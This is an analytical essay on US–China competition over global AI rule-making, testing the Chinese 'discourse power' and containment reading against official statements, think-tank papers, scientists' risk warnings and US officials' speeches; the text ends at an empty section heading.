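# Western ambitions to write global AI rules and Chinese suspicion of containment

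## What discourse power means and what the containment reading claims

Governments, companies and standards bodies are writing rules for how artificial intelligence (AI) will be built and sold around the world. The United States, its allies and China each want a large say in them. Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that the rules the West proposes, including those proposed in the name of safety, serve to restrain China's development. This view is the containment reading of Western AI policy.

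Events in the summer of 2026 gave both supporters and critics of the containment reading evidence to cite. In August, as Stanciuc reported in *Pax Silica* (2026), the US State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not work with Washington on AI and also join the rival body that China had launched in July. Washington hoped to deprive China of resources in the race for the most advanced AI, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Six weeks later, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi had already agreed on a government dialogue about AI when they met in Beijing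 in May, according to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University collection on AI in the two countries. The same administration was therefore trying to keep its partners out of China's AI institutions while it prepared to discuss AI accidents with China. Whether these efforts belong to a single policy depends on what purpose one thinks the talk of safety serves.

### Discourse power

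Chinese writers who hold the containment reading usually rely on the concept of *huayuquan* (话语权), or discourse power, which has no exact English equivalent. It is the ability to set the agenda, the vocabulary and the rules that others then have to follow. *Huayu* means speech or discourse. According to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), a Stanford University reference work, *quan* can stand for either of two identically pronounced Chinese words, one meaning "a right" and the other "power". The first sense expresses a grievance, that China has no equal voice, and the second an ambition. Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued for "power" in a Party newspaper in 2017, because China already had the right to express itself and the channels to do it. Xi Jinping voiced the grievance in 2013, when he complained that in global discourse the West was strong and China weak,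 and it has not gone away.

DigiChina found the first academic uses of the term "discourse power" in the late 1990s and the first use in a government document in 2011. Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party language, traces the term through the official press. In 2000 a commentator in the *People's Daily* used it to describe the weak position of Asian art beside Western art. In 2003 the Xinhua news agency applied it to Chinese carmakers, which needed their own research to compete abroad. The decisive change came in 2008, when foreign governments and media criticised China over unrest in Tibet, and more and more Chinese officials and communications scholars attributed the criticism to the country's weak discourse power. That argument resembles the containment reading, because both explain foreigners' moral objections by who holds power over the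 conversation.

China's economy and army had grown enormously, but its influence over world affairs had not kept pace. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *discursive power*, many Chinese nationalists explained this gap by arguing that the norms between states follow from cultural values over which China had little influence.

In November 2014 Xi called for reform of global governance that would give China and other developing countries more representation and more discourse power, as 张 recounts in *推进全球治理变革，构建世界新秩序*. The Party's Central Committee discussed its proposals for the 2016–20 Five-Year Plan at a meeting that Brødsgaard (2015) dates to 26–29 October 2015, and the plan introduced the phrase "institutional discourse power". China Daily's *制度性话语权(zhiguxing huayuquan)* (2015) defined this as China's overall capability to influence the system of global economic governance,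 including its direction, its decisions and their implementation. The Japanese political scientist Kamo Tomoki defines it more precisely in *中国の制度性話語権の提起とその展開* (加茂 2022), as power over what the organisations that shape the international order decide and how they carry it out. A state with this power can leave another state little choice about which way to move, without pressing it directly. *全球发展治理与中国全球发展治理话语权提升* (孙 2022), a paper on development policy by Sun Jisheng of China Foreign Affairs University, lists institutional discourse power alongside three other kinds, based on practice, ideas and theory.

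These authors want China to have more discourse power, and none of them treats it as a purely Western vice. *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022), a study by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, covers China's work in technical standards bodies and its founding of new multilateral organisations as ways of gaining that power.

### How discourse power is supposed to work

Applied to AI, the idea describes a chain of five steps that runs from a choice of words to a lead in the market.

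Discourse power starts with defining the problem. 朱 and 苏 (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua University commentary mainly about military AI, describe a dispute at UN weapons talks in July 2022. Argentina and nine other states with little AI industry wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and its allies proposed "good practices" to be followed throughout a weapon's life. Defining the problem as the weapon itself leads to a ban, while defining it as careless development and use leads to a set of procedures, which favors countries that already have them.

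Next, people settle on a vocabulary for the problem as it has been named. In military AI the word was "responsible". The Pentagon had issued six guidance documents on responsible AI by the time of a summit on the subject in The Hague in February 2023. During the summit, a senior US defence official told a reporter that China and Russia had published no procedures for ensuring that their military AI worked safely and reliably. Once "responsible" means having published such procedures, a country that hasn't published any looks irresponsible, whatever its engineers do. 朱 and 苏 reply that the United States has more advanced technology and more experience of using it in operations, so its rules were bound to come first. This is a fair point, but it does not make the request for published procedures unreasonable, since someone who worried only about accidents would make the same request.

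The vocabulary then goes into technical standards, purchasing conditions and licences, which have practical consequences. Some standards consist mostly of terminology, such as the one on AI concepts and terms that two international standards organisations jointly published in July 2022. At a standards meeting in 2016, Wang Xiujun, then deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said that "whoever sets standards has discourse power", in DigiChina's translation.

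Once a standard is set, the costs of meeting it fall on latecomers. A firm that helped to write the standard has usually designed its product to fit, while a firm that arrives later has to redesign, document and test its product or stay out of the market. 鲁, 田 and colleagues (2023) complain that developing countries can often only accept the standards that developed countries write, and so share little in the gains. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies led their report, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building International Rules for AI Development"). Latecomers can face these costs even without rivalry between states. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that American startups and their investors make a similar argument about domestic regulation.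 They say that only large companies will be able to afford registration and safety evaluations.

In the last step, the lead sustains itself, because customers and money go to the firms that already comply, and those firms bring more products and experience to the next round of rule-writing. 鲁 and colleagues argue that the United States and Europe reason this way and regard holding the initiative in AI rules as an important part of keeping their technological and industrial advantage. American analysts attribute the same reasoning to Beijing, and Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country which sets standards instead of following them can consolidate its technological lead.

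The chain can fail at any step, even though both sides believe in it. Governments may sign up to a vocabulary too vague to commit anyone, buyers may ignore a voluntary standard, and the costs of a strict rule may fall on firms in the country that wrote it. Evidence that a government got its words into a document therefore shows influence, but harm to a rival needs separate proof.

### Four aims and one ambiguous word

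This dispute involves four activities that are easy to confuse. Rule-setting means shaping the technical standards, norms, treaties or market conditions under which firms build AI and sell it abroad. Competition means trying to outdo a rival, by training a stronger model or winning more customers, while leaving the rival free to try the same. Containment means trying to limit the rival's capacity, and a government that practises it will accept losses of its own, such as forgone chip sales, to do so. Risk reduction means trying to make harm less likely, whoever builds the system.

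One rough way to tell a measure meant to compete from one meant to reduce risk is to ask how a government would feel if its rival copied it. A government that wants to reduce risk should be pleased when its rival copies its safeguards, whereas a competitor would rather not have its best product copied. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites this as a precedent for AI.

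Actual policies mix the four. According to Cai in Guancha.cn, the first Trump administration mostly restricted particular Chinese firms and transactions. The Biden administration targeted the points in the supply chain that determine how capable Chinese AI can become, which is containment in the strict sense, even if the controls also had other purposes. The second Trump administration has also tried to get other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, and most of that effort is competition and rule-setting.

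The risk that matters most here is catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from advanced AI through misuse (such as biological weapons or cyberattacks) or loss of human control. Scientists disagree about how likely it is, and some people in AI policy think the subject distracts from harms that AI already does. A reader can agree with the sceptics and still accept that other people's fears are sincere.

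Translation also makes motives harder to read. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Sheehan points out that this blurs extreme risks from AI with the cybersecurity of models and control over politically sensitive content. Standards that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025 use the word broadly. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 *anquan* risks. According to the China Media Project, the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Elsewhere the word is closer to the English "safety". When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, it did so in a passage on disaster prevention, after food and drug safety and biosafety. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

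When a Western official proposes talks on AI safety, the Chinese translation uses *anquan*, a word that also refers to protecting the state. English readers, in turn, may take a Chinese pledge on *anquan* as agreement about catastrophic risk when its signatories are also thinking of censorship. The China Media Project has raised this worry about a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024.

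### The containment reading in four claims

People who state the containment reading tend to state it whole. It consists of four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. The United States and its allies say openly that they want to write the rules for AI.
2. They want to do so at China's expense.
3. The rules would in fact hold China back.
4. Western concern about catastrophic risk is a pretext.

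Speeches and strategy papers are enough to check claim 1. Claim 2 requires more evidence, since a government can want to write the rules without wanting them to put China at a disadvantage. 朱 and 苏 assert both claims, arguing that developed countries use "soft rules" (non-binding principles and codes) to build up their own advantage, and use their dominance of governance bodies to form small circles against China.

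Claim 3 is about effects, so evidence about intentions cannot settle it. Cai is certain that Washington wants to contain China, but she thinks the restrictions on advanced chips have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. Her example in Guancha.cn is Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model whose developers concede that it still trails the strongest American systems. She still expects the pressure to raise costs in the short term, and warns that it could entrench the gap if China responds with duplicated effort or low-grade substitutes.

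Claim 4 is about sincerity, and it does not follow from the other three. Even if claims 1 to 3 are true, sincere fear could explain the conduct they describe. A government that fears an AI catastrophe and trusts itself more than it trusts Beijing would want to write the rules. It would also not want China to build the most dangerous systems first, and it would choose measures that work. A cynical government might do the same things. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the concern itself, such as whether officials drop it when it stops being useful against China.

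In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, 鲁 and colleagues treated evidence of British ambition as evidence that safety was a pretext. The British government had presented the summit as a way to coordinate countries' approaches to AI risk. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had also talked of strengthening joint British and American leadership in future technologies, and 鲁 and colleagues thought this remark accidentally revealed Britain's "true intention". The remark is good evidence for claim 1, but it isn't evidence about whether Sunak was worried about AI, because a politician can want influence for his country and also want dangerous models tested.

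The suspicion is partly reasonable. When a safety rule happens to favour the people proposing it, Chinese readers are entitled to give less weight to what those people say about their motives. But settling what the motives are requires a further premise, which the Center for Strategic Translation finds in Party thought as far back as Mao, who insisted that no idea could be separated from the class interest or political programme of whoever put it forward. Chinese discussions of Western discourse power apply this premise when they treat "human rights" and "universal values" as instruments of American power and not as real commitments. Anyone who accepts it needs little further argument for claim 4.

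The premise is a problem for the argument because it applies to everybody. 鲁 and colleagues urge China to seek the leading role in making international AI rules, and they also describe AI safety risks as a challenge that humanity has to face together. By the reasoning they apply to Sunak, their call for Chinese leadership would show that their concern about shared risks is a cover story. They evidently do not believe China is using safety this way, and there is no good reason to suspect them of it either.

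Some Chinese scholars accept most of the containment reading but not claim 4. In the same Guancha.cn interview, Cai describes nearly a decade of American pressure, then proposes that the two countries look for common methods of testing frontier models, including whether a model makes biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain and whether AI agents depart from human objectives. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), Lu Chuanying, lead author of the 2023 report, and Cai Yue, a colleague at Tongji University, describe an American policy of systematic sanctions and rebuilt alliances, but still see considerable room for the two countries to work together on AI safety and international standards.

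## What Chinese officials and scholars say about Western AI rules and AI risk

In its public statements on AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry stops well short of saying that Western rules are meant to contain China. Its spokespeople object to monopoly and rivalry, usually without naming a Western rule or saying whose motives they doubt. Scholars at state-backed institutes identify both and offer evidence. Some of these scholars also think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, as do several of China's best-known computer scientists.

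### Official statements and state media

Asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). She said China's proposals aimed for an open, just and "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development. The term "non-discriminatory" implies that somebody is discriminating, but she did not say who. On 14 September, her colleague Guo Jiakun responded more sharply to American executives' calls for a slowdown, warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

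China's language at the United Nations has been just as general. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, China proposed five principles: put ethics first, keep AI safe and controllable, be fair, be open, and use AI peacefully. The list comes from *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), the English edition of the report that claimed to have found Britain's "true intention" in a remark by Rishi Sunak.

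State media are blunter. In March 2025 the Party-run Global Times published *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, a column by Ding Gang, a senior editor at the *People's Daily*. It compares American warnings about Chinese AI with CoCom, the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the socialist bloc. Ding thinks Washington really fears a stronger and more influential China. But he is criticizing an Economist article about AI in warfare and the views of Pentagon officials and think-tank experts, all of which concern the danger from China rather than from AI itself. The column does not discuss accidents or loss of control.

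### Three scholarly cases for suspicion

Lu and colleagues make the broadest case. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-affiliated think tank, issued their report jointly with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and a Peking University centre, according to CISS's November 2023 announcement.

Some Chinese critics quote American strategy papers that aim at "promoting cooperation with allies" and "building world leadership in emerging technologies". They say Washington pursues these aims in defence through NATO and the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia. For technical standards it uses a working group of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, and for values the Summit for Democracy. They argue that the United States collects praise for its ideas inside these "small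 circles" and then promotes them to everyone else as global ideas. They conclude that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are trying to monopolise international AI rule-making.

The quotations are good evidence for claim 1, that Western governments openly want to write the rules, but the word "monopolise" overstates the evidence. Lu and colleagues criticise the February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague for leaving out Russia. But they also report that the organisers invited more than 80 countries, that the Chinese delegate set out China's principles, and that China signed the joint statement along with the United States and dozens of others. The report also attributes developing countries' lack of influence partly to their weak AI industries and their own lack of interest in rule-making.

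Claim 4, that safety is a pretext, appears only in the passage on Britain. Lu and colleagues are suspicious of governments that host summits, but they take scientists' warnings at face value. They call value alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human goals and values, one of the major challenges in the field, and they recommend testing models for hazardous capabilities. They also quote the 2023 statement in which researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and do not ask whose interests the statement serves.

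In May 2025 the US Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports and issued new guidance in its place. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, examined the change in *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025). The paper argues that the change is part of a two-part plan, which it names with a pun on a Chinese saying about household budgets. *Kaiyuan* ("opening the source") refers to spreading American technology around the world, and *jieliu* ("cutting off the flow") to suppressing China's "global AI discourse power". The paper says the goal is a worldwide AI ecosystem that excludes China.

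CICIR cites Washington's stated aim of winning the competition with China, and American complaints that the old rule might push other countries into the Chinese camp. It also cites the new guidance, which it summarizes as treating the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation of US export controls. The guidance is strong evidence for claim 2, that the United States wants to write the rules at China's expense, because it affects Chinese sales in third countries. CICIR's argument is about chips and markets, so it neither depends on claim 4 nor supports it. CICIR also wrongly predicted that controls on China would only tighten. In January 2026, the Commerce Department moved some advanced chips for Chinese buyers from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

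Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a leaked American draft that would have sorted foreign chip purchases by size. Even a buyer of fewer than 1,000 top Nvidia processors would probably have had to meet conditions. For projects with more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The paper considers the draft alongside a new programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, and infers a division of labour in which the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents".

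In this account, the main victims are third countries in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, which have to give up some control over their own data centres to get the chips. The argument is therefore more about American dominance than about the containment of China. Its weakness is that Washington withdrew the draft in March 2026, and a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views. The account reports both facts but still treats the draft as a clue to where policy is going. Its strongest evidence comes from Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, who worried that licence requirements covering the whole world looked like leverage over allies "rather than for security".

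What Chinese writers were suspicious of changed between 2023 and 2026. Lu and colleagues wrote about a safety summit, while the CICIR and Fudan papers addressed an open bid for markets. Zhao Minghao of Fudan's Center for American Studies observes that American policy has shifted from governing risk to accelerating innovation, and he proposes gradual dialogue in response (*China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, 2026). As Washington talks less about risk, its critics have less reason to call risk a pretext. The dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, is an exception. American AI companies have described Chinese distillation as theft and a threat to national security. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) puts both charges in quotation marks and calls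 the technique widely accepted in the industry.

Other scholars accept that America is ambitious but draw different conclusions. Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0*, a study of American policy towards China, agree that Washington has kept trying to hold down Chinese high technology. They doubt that Washington can keep this up, because its allies have too little reason to help. That counts against claim 3, that the rules would in fact hold China back. Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, stays close to the official line and accuses Western countries of seeking "absolute security" in AI governance, which in Chinese diplomacy means making oneself safe in ways that harm others. This complaint is serious but is not claim 4, since a country that wants absolute security is presumably afraid of something.

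In *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究* (2026), Fudan scholars Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan apply the idea of discourse power to Japan. They describe how Tokyo gained influence by preparing draft texts for international AI talks and sharing its own regulatory practices. They present this as effective diplomacy and say that states must get their own interests into global rules if those rules are to meet their needs. If this also applies to the United States, much of claim 1 is no longer a criticism.

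### Chinese warnings about catastrophic risk

Chinese scientists wrote about catastrophic AI risk before the country's leaders did. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It warned that a system able to improve itself could far surpass people, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic", as Sheehan reports. Another author was Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper confused about remedies. The paper suggests using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values, but soon afterwards calls this extremely difficult.

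The best-known joint warnings came in late 2023. In October Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner, and the technology policy scholar Xue Lan joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that raised the possibility of human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Soon afterwards Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, and signed a statement on reducing the risks of the most advanced AI.

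The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024 and recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the statement. His signature is stronger evidence of concern than a general expression of worry, because the red lines would apply to his own company while it was trying to catch up with American rivals. However, the statement was only a recommendation and did not bind Zhipu.

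These scientists do not all agree. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, said research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

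Some Chinese scholars also reject a Western way of describing AI risk without calling the risk invented. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue against treating AI like nuclear technology. They say the comparison hides real differences between the two technologies and encourages people to see a new Cold War between only two countries. They want a framework that fits AI better so that countries can cooperate on AI safety.

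Xiao Qian, a foreign policy scholar and deputy director of CISS, published *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* on 13 May 2026, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing. The essay appeared in Chinese in a Tsinghua collection in June. Xiao (2026) singles out two dangers. AI could make sophisticated cyberattacks easier, and it could help small groups misuse biology in ways once possible only for advanced state laboratories. She adds that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. She proposes joint discussion of safety testing and better communication about major incidents.

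Xiao also writes that not every aspect of AI governance "should be viewed through the framework of technological containment". She addresses this to Washington, which she thinks is too inclined to treat China purely as a rival, so she is not telling Chinese readers that their suspicion is mistaken. She agrees that the United States increasingly presents export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security, but she rejects the inference from this to claim 4. Lu Chuanying, who also sees room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, wrote the opening essay in Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a CISS collection on the danger of terrorists and criminal groups misusing advanced AI.

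The leadership's language on AI risk changed in July 2026, when Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to his use of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". Xi had used the term in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave AI's "inherent and secondary" risks a prominent place.

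Neither Arcesati nor Lu is sure what he meant. Arcesati says that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech shows that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems that pursue goals of their own. Lu suggests a strategic motive, because a country whose models are approaching the frontier has more reason to show foreign customers that it takes their fears seriously. Arcesati also mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models. She can't tell whether the reason would be safety or fear of losing know-how, a doubt Chinese scholars also have about American export controls.

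The government also maintains an AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends responses. The authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the next day that it updated the classification and made recommendations on technical countermeasures and governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not list the risks. In the same answer, he called for safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and repeated Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks.

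He also promised AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". That phrase is much older, and Sheehan found that for years the context suggested it meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not technical safety. "Getting out of control" is harder to read that way, so it is more informative. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), an Indian report on the same briefing, describes China as trying to present itself as supporting both rapid development and stronger safeguards.

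### How Chinese tech media received Western safety essays

Chinese coverage of Western writing on AI risk is one test of whether the containment reading shapes how Chinese people see all Western talk of the subject. Calvin Duff looked for that reading in the coverage during a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and published the results in AI Frontiers as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). He collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four essays that forecast superintelligent AI within a few years. The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

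Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay dominant, and Amodei supports chip controls against China and describes the Communist Party as a grave threat. Even so, 85% of the pieces took no position on the essay they discussed. Most pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates that coverage of "AI 2027" and coverage of Amodei's essay each reached over a million readers.

Chinese coverage of the four essays omitted much of their politics. Only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60% for pieces on "AI 2027" and 18% for pieces on Amodei's essay. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A financial news site published nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors and contributors made most of these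 cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some pieces discuss the passages about China.

The omissions make the 85% hard to interpret. Many readers never saw the passages most likely to convince them that American safety writers want to contain China, so their calm reaction to the rest is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the full essays. A neutral summary also doesn't imply agreement. The sample covers only people who thought the essays worth writing about, and one researcher judged the tone. Still, the study shows that Chinese tech writers can present these fears to a large audience as worth taking seriously, without treating them as an American trick. Duff also concluded in May that China had no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI, though Xi's speech two months later may have begun to supply one.

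### Reading public statements under censorship

The Chinese state sets limits on debate about AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) reports that censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a proposed national cyber identification system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Complaints about job losses and scams can still appear, especially when writers present them as part of responsible governance.

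Silence is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese scholars believe. Some may see a case for American chip controls even if none defends them publicly. The number of articles expressing suspicion of the United States is not a measure of belief either, because such views are safe to publish. CICIR's article is good evidence of what a think tank under the security ministry wants the public to think, but weaker evidence of what its researchers would say in private.

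Warnings about catastrophe are also weaker evidence of what a speaker believes, particularly since Xi began using the language himself. Xue Lan told the *People's Daily* in July 2026 that loss of control was the most worrying kind of AI risk, and that AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers (translated by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, 2026). The interview came out soon after Xi's speech and is full of praise for the Party, so on its own it would reveal little about Xue's beliefs. But he had signed the extinction warning almost three years earlier.

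Logogram draws mainly on Chinese-language sources, including many speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The essay also argues that if Chinese scientists' warnings were a show for foreigners, most should appear in English. It allows that they may have other motives, such as wanting to join a global class of far-sighted scientists. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

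Spending on safety research is harder to fake than public concern about AI risk. Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai runs one of the largest AI safety research groups in China, while Huang's academy in Beijing has produced little such research, despite his warnings. Sheehan found in 2024 that China's leading AI companies published little safety work compared with their American counterparts.

Some of the best evidence is not public. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Tsinghua collection of June 2026. Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. Xiao says she has seen firsthand that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, but people who did not attend cannot check her account.

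## What US and allied governments have said about writing AI rules

Chinese scholars who think Washington wants to write the world's AI rules can quote American presidents and cabinet members saying so. Biden administration officials said it repeatedly in 2021, in much the same words Barack Obama had used about trade, and the Trump administration put its own version into its AI strategy in 2025. The reasons these officials gave are less well known than their slogans, but matter more for judging whether the aim is to contain China.

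### The trade precedent

On 5 October 2015 the United States and 11 other countries finished negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that left China out. The same day, Obama (2015) said in *Statement by the President on the Trans-Pacific Partnership* that "we can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy". He said America should write them, to open markets for its products and set high standards for workers and the environment. The South China Morning Post reported that in his weekly address that Saturday, he described China as a competitor that did not share America's values.

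Obama (2016) made the case at greater length the following May in a newspaper article, *The TPP would let America, not China, lead the way*. He warned that China was negotiating a rival trade deal with 15 other countries, which would not stop unfair competition from state-owned companies, keep the internet open or protect intellectual property. He argued that the TPP would do all three, remove more than 18,000 foreign taxes on American goods and strengthen national security. "America should write the rules. America should call the shots," he wrote, and other countries should play by the rules that America and its partners set.

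At a meeting with former officials of both parties, Obama said that if the United States failed to complete the TPP, China and other economic competitors would fill the void with rules that "will not be to our advantage". His argument assumes that somebody will write the rules anyway, which makes writing them first look like self-defence. Beijing could make the same argument, which works whether or not the other side's rules would be any worse.

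Congress never approved the TPP, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. Obama's statements are good evidence of what he wanted, but not of who would write the rules for Pacific trade.

### From trade to technology

Within a month of taking office, Joe Biden told European leaders that "we must shape the rules that will govern the advance of technology" (*Remarks by President Biden at the 2021 Virtual Munich Security Conference*, 2021). He mentioned AI, biotechnology and behaviour in cyberspace, and wanted the rules to "lift people up". Shortly before this in the speech, he had asked Europe to prepare for long-term strategic competition with China and had accused the Chinese government of economic abuses and coercion.

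In the same speech, Biden said he did not want to pit East against West, and that competition must not prevent cooperation on problems that affect everyone. He then discussed the pandemic, climate change and nuclear proliferation as problems of this kind. He had treated AI as a matter of competition, in which democracies had to get their own rules in place.

The Hill's *Biden calls for creating 'rules' on cyber, tech* described Biden's speech as a call for "rules of the road", a phrase that is not in the transcript. Biden was more explicit in June, when he wrote in the Washington Post that "market democracies, not China or anyone else", should write this century's rules for trade and technology (Republic World, 2021).

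The fullest set of statements came on 13 July 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held a conference in Washington on emerging technology. The commission was an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *US and allies must set 'democratic' rules for artificial intelligence* (Fromer and Xu Klein, 2021) reports that Congress created it in 2018, mainly to deal with the risks that lawmakers saw in China's technological progress. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was the bluntest speaker, saying, "We can't let China write the rules around AI." She wanted rules that fitted democratic values, and listed freedom and openness, human rights, privacy and the protection of intellectual property, which is also a commercial interest of American companies.

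Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (2021) to "organize the rules of the road for the 21st century" with partners and allies. He said the whole effort meant "redesigning the field on which future technology competition will play out". He wanted democracies rather than autocracies to decide the outcomes in standards organisations. He expected the work to happen in many separate groups rather than a single forum, because allies preferred that and he thought it got better results.

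Sullivan said he feared surveillance systems that could punish and condition people's behaviour on a large scale, automated disinformation, and rivals who used their hold on supply chains as leverage. These are serious dangers, but they all come from how governments might choose to use technology that works. He did not mention AI systems that escape human control or help somebody kill large numbers of people.

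Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, was more open about the commercial side in *Address to the National Security Commission* (Blinken, 2021). He wanted the United States and its partners to remain the world's "standard setters", so that democratic values and universal rights would stay at the centre of innovation. He also said the American approach to technical standards would help American companies compete "on a level playing field". He cited a success at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards. Some countries had proposed facial recognition norms there that he thought could threaten human rights, and the United States had gathered governments and businesses to stop them.

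Blinken also came closer than the others to voicing concern about catastrophe. He wanted "the world" to share an understanding of how to use AI responsibly in national defence, as it had worked out rules for conventional and nuclear weapons. Such rules would reduce the risk of proliferation and prevent escalation or accidents. Rivals share these dangers, and he did not limit the rule-writing to democracies.

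In *US Says "Democracy Is Under Threat" at New Technology Meeting*, a report for the South Korean outlet Asia Economy, Kim described the conference as a meeting "to Contain China" and Blinken's speech as a strong message of containment. South Korea is an American ally, and Blinken mentioned a new technology agreement with it in the same speech. Evidently, even people with no loyalty to Beijing could interpret the speeches as Chinese critics did.

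### Allied versions and the turn to risk

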